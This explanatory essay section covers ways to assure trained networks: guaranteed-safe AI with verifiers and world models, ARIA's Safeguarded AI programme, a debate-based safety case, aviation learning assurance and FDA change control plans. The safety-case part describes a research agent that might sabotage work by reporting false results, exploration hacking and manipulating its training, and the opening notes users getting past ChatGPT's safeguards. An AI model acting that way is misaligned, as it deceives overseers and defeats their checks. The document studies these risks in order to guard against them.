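Engineers can also check each action a network takes, instead of the network as a whole. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of such methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in very capable systems, noting that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had tested it for months.

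Their proposal has three components. The safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, so despite its name it is a requirement in Jackson's sense. The world model describes how the system's actions affect the world. The verifier checks that the system satisfies the safety specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

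For example, suppose a trained network controls the heater in a greenhouse:

- The safety specification is that the temperature must never go above 30°C.
- The world model is that the greenhouse warms by at most 0.5°C a minute when the heater is on, and doesn't warm when it is off.
- The verifier is a short program. It works out the highest temperature that the network's request could lead to, and blocks the request if that is above 30°C.

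If it is 28°C and the network requests three minutes of heating, the temperature can reach at most 29.5°C, so the verifier allows it. Five minutes could take it to 30.5°C, so the verifier blocks the request and the heater stays off. Before anyone has trained the network, the designer can show that the greenhouse will stay at or below 30°C whatever the network requests. As with the load limiter on the gripper, the claim is narrower than the customer might like, because the plants could still freeze if the network never requested heat.

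In this arrangement, the verifier restores the derivation premise. The world model contains the environment premise, as K does in K, S ⊢ R, and the measure premise depends on the safety specification. Someone still has to check that the thermometer and the switch conform to their specifications, but the weights no longer have to meet one.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. The options for the world model range from having none, through a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, to models fully audited by experts or formally verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the possible behaviour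 it has not yet covered.

Some of their examples seem achievable fairly soon, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but proving this would require finding its beliefs in the weights.

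### How much the world model has to carry

The main objection is that the proposal moves the difficulty into the world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that models of the real world and data about its initial conditions will be too poor to support strong guarantees. His example is NASA's Perseverance lander, whose engineers could guarantee that its software was free of certain bugs, but not that it would land safely on Mars. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

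The greenhouse has the same weakness. If the designer measured the heating rate of 0.5°C a minute on cloudy days, the sun and the heater together might warm the greenhouse by 0.9°C a minute in sunshine. Three minutes of heating would then take it from 28°C to 30.7°C, although the verifier had correctly proved that this couldn't happen in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% over 10 steps, 90% over 100 and 37% over 1,000, which is a good reason to verify a system for short periods and then check again. But someone has to justify the 0.1%, and it has to include the chance that the designer forgot about something like the sun.

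They also say that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an outsider can take a thermometer to the greenhouse and dispute the 0.5°C. Their other reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case it must be possible to model the world accurately. This reply seems weaker, because a planner only needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. Even if a network contains an accurate model of the world, people may not be able to extract it in a form they can check.

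*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, adds that the model can be inexact if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it never rules out something that could happen. A designer worried about the sun could assume that the greenhouse warms by up to 10°C a minute. That is almost certainly true, but at 28°C the verifier would then allow only 12 seconds of heating at a time. A very cautious model can make a system useless, and a commenter on the same essay calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". Useful models are clearly feasible for greenhouses, but nobody has produced one for the effects of a chatbot's advice on its readers.

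The essay also recommends a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model predicted and switches to a backup if they differ. If the greenhouse warmed by 0.9°C in the first minute, the monitor would turn the heater off at 28.9°C. A monitor is useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor can reveal that the world model is wrong. The commenter disagrees, and thinks a guarantee would make a monitor pointless. A monitor works best when trouble develops slowly enough for the backup to stop it. It would help much less after an AI model had told somebody how to make a biological weapon.

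A developer might train a network to be the world model, since nobody can write one by hand for a complicated setting. The verifier's guarantee would then depend on a second network that nobody designed. Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't show that such a model is safe to rely on, because errors elsewhere in the system can also lead to unsafe decisions.

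### The change of course at ARIA

The best-funded attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI behind a verified gatekeeper in safety-critical work and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only this way.

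In late 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general-purpose models to have many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The programme later dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical processes. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now invites teams to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will then try to break.

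ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and an agreement looks unlikely, so the change doesn't show that adequate world models are impossible. But it does move the programme to a field where they are easier to write. Security software mostly deals with other software, and its designers can list what they assume an attacker can do. Ammann cites a good precedent, the American military programme HACMS, whose verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Still, the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems came mostly from wrong assumptions about neighbouring software.

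The new work also differs in that its proofs are about programs that an AI model writes, not the model itself. How the model was trained therefore matters much less, because a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter who or what produced it.

Some of the theoretical projects on ARIA's *Funded projects* page study certificates for networks that control machines. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. One example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl, so the system can't escape. Suppose a machine's distance from its target is x, and one step later it is 0.8x + u, where u is the network's correction. If u is never larger than a tenth of x, the distance shrinks by at least 10% at every step. Anyone can check this with a line of algebra, but someone must first show that the network's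 corrections are that small, or add a part that limits them.

### A safety case that relies on training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Most published sketches of safety cases for advanced AI rely on tests of the finished model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on theory about how the model was trained, which is closer to what a design claim needs.

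They imagine an AI company that uses an agent to do research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

The company trains the agent by having it debate. One debater breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. A simulated human judge decides whether the last claim they reach is true, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. Following every branch of an argument would take far too long, so the hope is that two good debaters will reach the same result by following just one, much as a single game between strong Go players is evidence of which moves were best.

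The safety case has four main claims. The agent has learned to debate almost as well as possible, an agent that debates this well is wrong only in a small fraction of cases, the fraction stays small during use, and that many errors can't cause a disaster. The first two support the derivation premise, and the last two support the environment premise. The measure premise comes in through the judge, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. The argument makes several assumptions about training:

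- Networks that debate almost perfectly exist and need only a realistic amount of computing. Buhl and colleagues expect a mathematical proof to support this.
- Training can find such networks in a reasonable time. The evidence so far is a theorem about much simpler games, and training could get stuck on a worse strategy.
- The agent doesn't avoid trying good strategies in order to stop training from reinforcing them. This is called exploration hacking, and nobody yet knows how to rule it out.
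- The agent can't manipulate how training changes its weights. They consider this reasonable for an agent that is only slightly better than people.
- Debaters can't win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either of them to find, and the judge makes few systematic mistakes.
- The company keeps holding debates and retraining the agent while it is in use, often enough to stop the error rate from rising.

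A developer could prove some of this before training, such as what the best strategy in the debate game is. But somebody has to examine the training run and the finished network to know whether a particular agent has learned that strategy. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument from their sketch, though it does list what researchers would have to establish.

The sketch also depends heavily on the data centre. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets, and at most ten of them (0.1%) are bad. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent will choose those ten actions to do as much harm as possible, so the company has to show that no ten actions could cause a disaster. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't work when a few errors can do great harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

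*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this field for using safety cases mainly to justify releasing a finished model. Established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to decide how to reduce its hazards. While there is still time to change the plan for a model, an early safety case can show that the plan doesn't address a risk such as exploration hacking, though it can't show that the untrained model is safe.

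### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators have long approved software partly based on how a company developed it. Under the main standard, DO-178C, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to the requirements. This reveals requirements that have no code and code that has no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for. Tracing supports the derivation premise because a reviewer can follow the reasoning from each requirement to the lines of code that meet it.

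Running all the code in tests and tracing it to requirements doesn't work as assurance for a network that looks for a runway in camera images. The code is a short program that multiplies and adds, and one photograph is enough to run nearly all of it. How the network handles a wet runway depends on millions of weights, and nobody can point to which ones meet the wet-runway requirement or show that none of them does anything unwanted. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes such functions as inferred from data, not hard-coded from requirements.

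The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces it to a joint study with a Swiss start-up. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data covers those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They record how they trained the network and test whether it works on new data and tolerates small changes in its input. Finally, they check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained.

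The last step supports conformity, and the work on data supports the environment premise. For the runway camera, engineers might list four kinds of weather, three kinds of light, five distances and ten types of runway. That makes 600 combinations, or 60,000 images if they want 100 of each.

For derivation, learning assurance replaces much of the tracing with a statistical argument. Such an argument can't easily establish the level of safety usual in aviation. About 3,000 independent tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a network fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Designers of large aircraft typically have to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure to show directly.

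Designers can rely less on the network by adding other components. Dalrymple and colleagues note that failure rates multiply when components fail independently, so two detectors that each miss one runway in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. But two networks might miss the same runways. Chang and colleagues found that language models tended to fail on the same prompts even when pretrained separately on different data. A radio signal from the airport is probably a better check on the camera than a second network, because fog doesn't affect radio signals and cameras in the same way.

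The rules are unfinished. EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on a standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025, and *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE lists supporting documents for mid-2027, including a study of gaps in how the standard covers reinforcement learning. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

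### Approving the next version of a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a trained network in advance. A company normally needs a new authorization for each significant change to a medical device, which makes regular retraining awkward. It can now include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

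According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the changes, explains how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. An early plan of this kind covered future modifications to Caption Guidance, which helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized Caption Guidance in February 2020.

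Suppose a company sells software that finds broken bones in X-rays. In its plan, the company might commit to retraining the network on new X-rays from the same types of scanner, testing each version on 400 X-rays of fractures, and releasing only versions that find at least 92% of them. (A real plan would also limit false alarms.) The FDA has to judge whether a network that passes these tests would be good enough for patients, but it doesn't have to predict what any retrained network will do.

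The fixed list of scanners supports the environment premise, and the FDA's review of the test supports the measure premise. The test takes the place of a derivation, but a version can pass it by luck. A network that really finds only 90% of fractures has about a 10% chance of scoring 92% or more on 400 X-rays. If the company tried ten such networks, each on fresh X-rays, at least one would have about a 65% chance of passing. The plan can reduce this risk by limiting attempts or raising the pass mark.

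These plans also work only for changes that a company can describe in advance. The FDA has already reviewed the original device, and the next version must keep its intended use, so it will do the same job on similar patients. Developers of general-purpose AI models could also commit to tests before a training run and refuse to release a model that failed them. But people want the next model largely because it will do things the current one can't, and it is hard to write a test for an ability nobody has foreseen.
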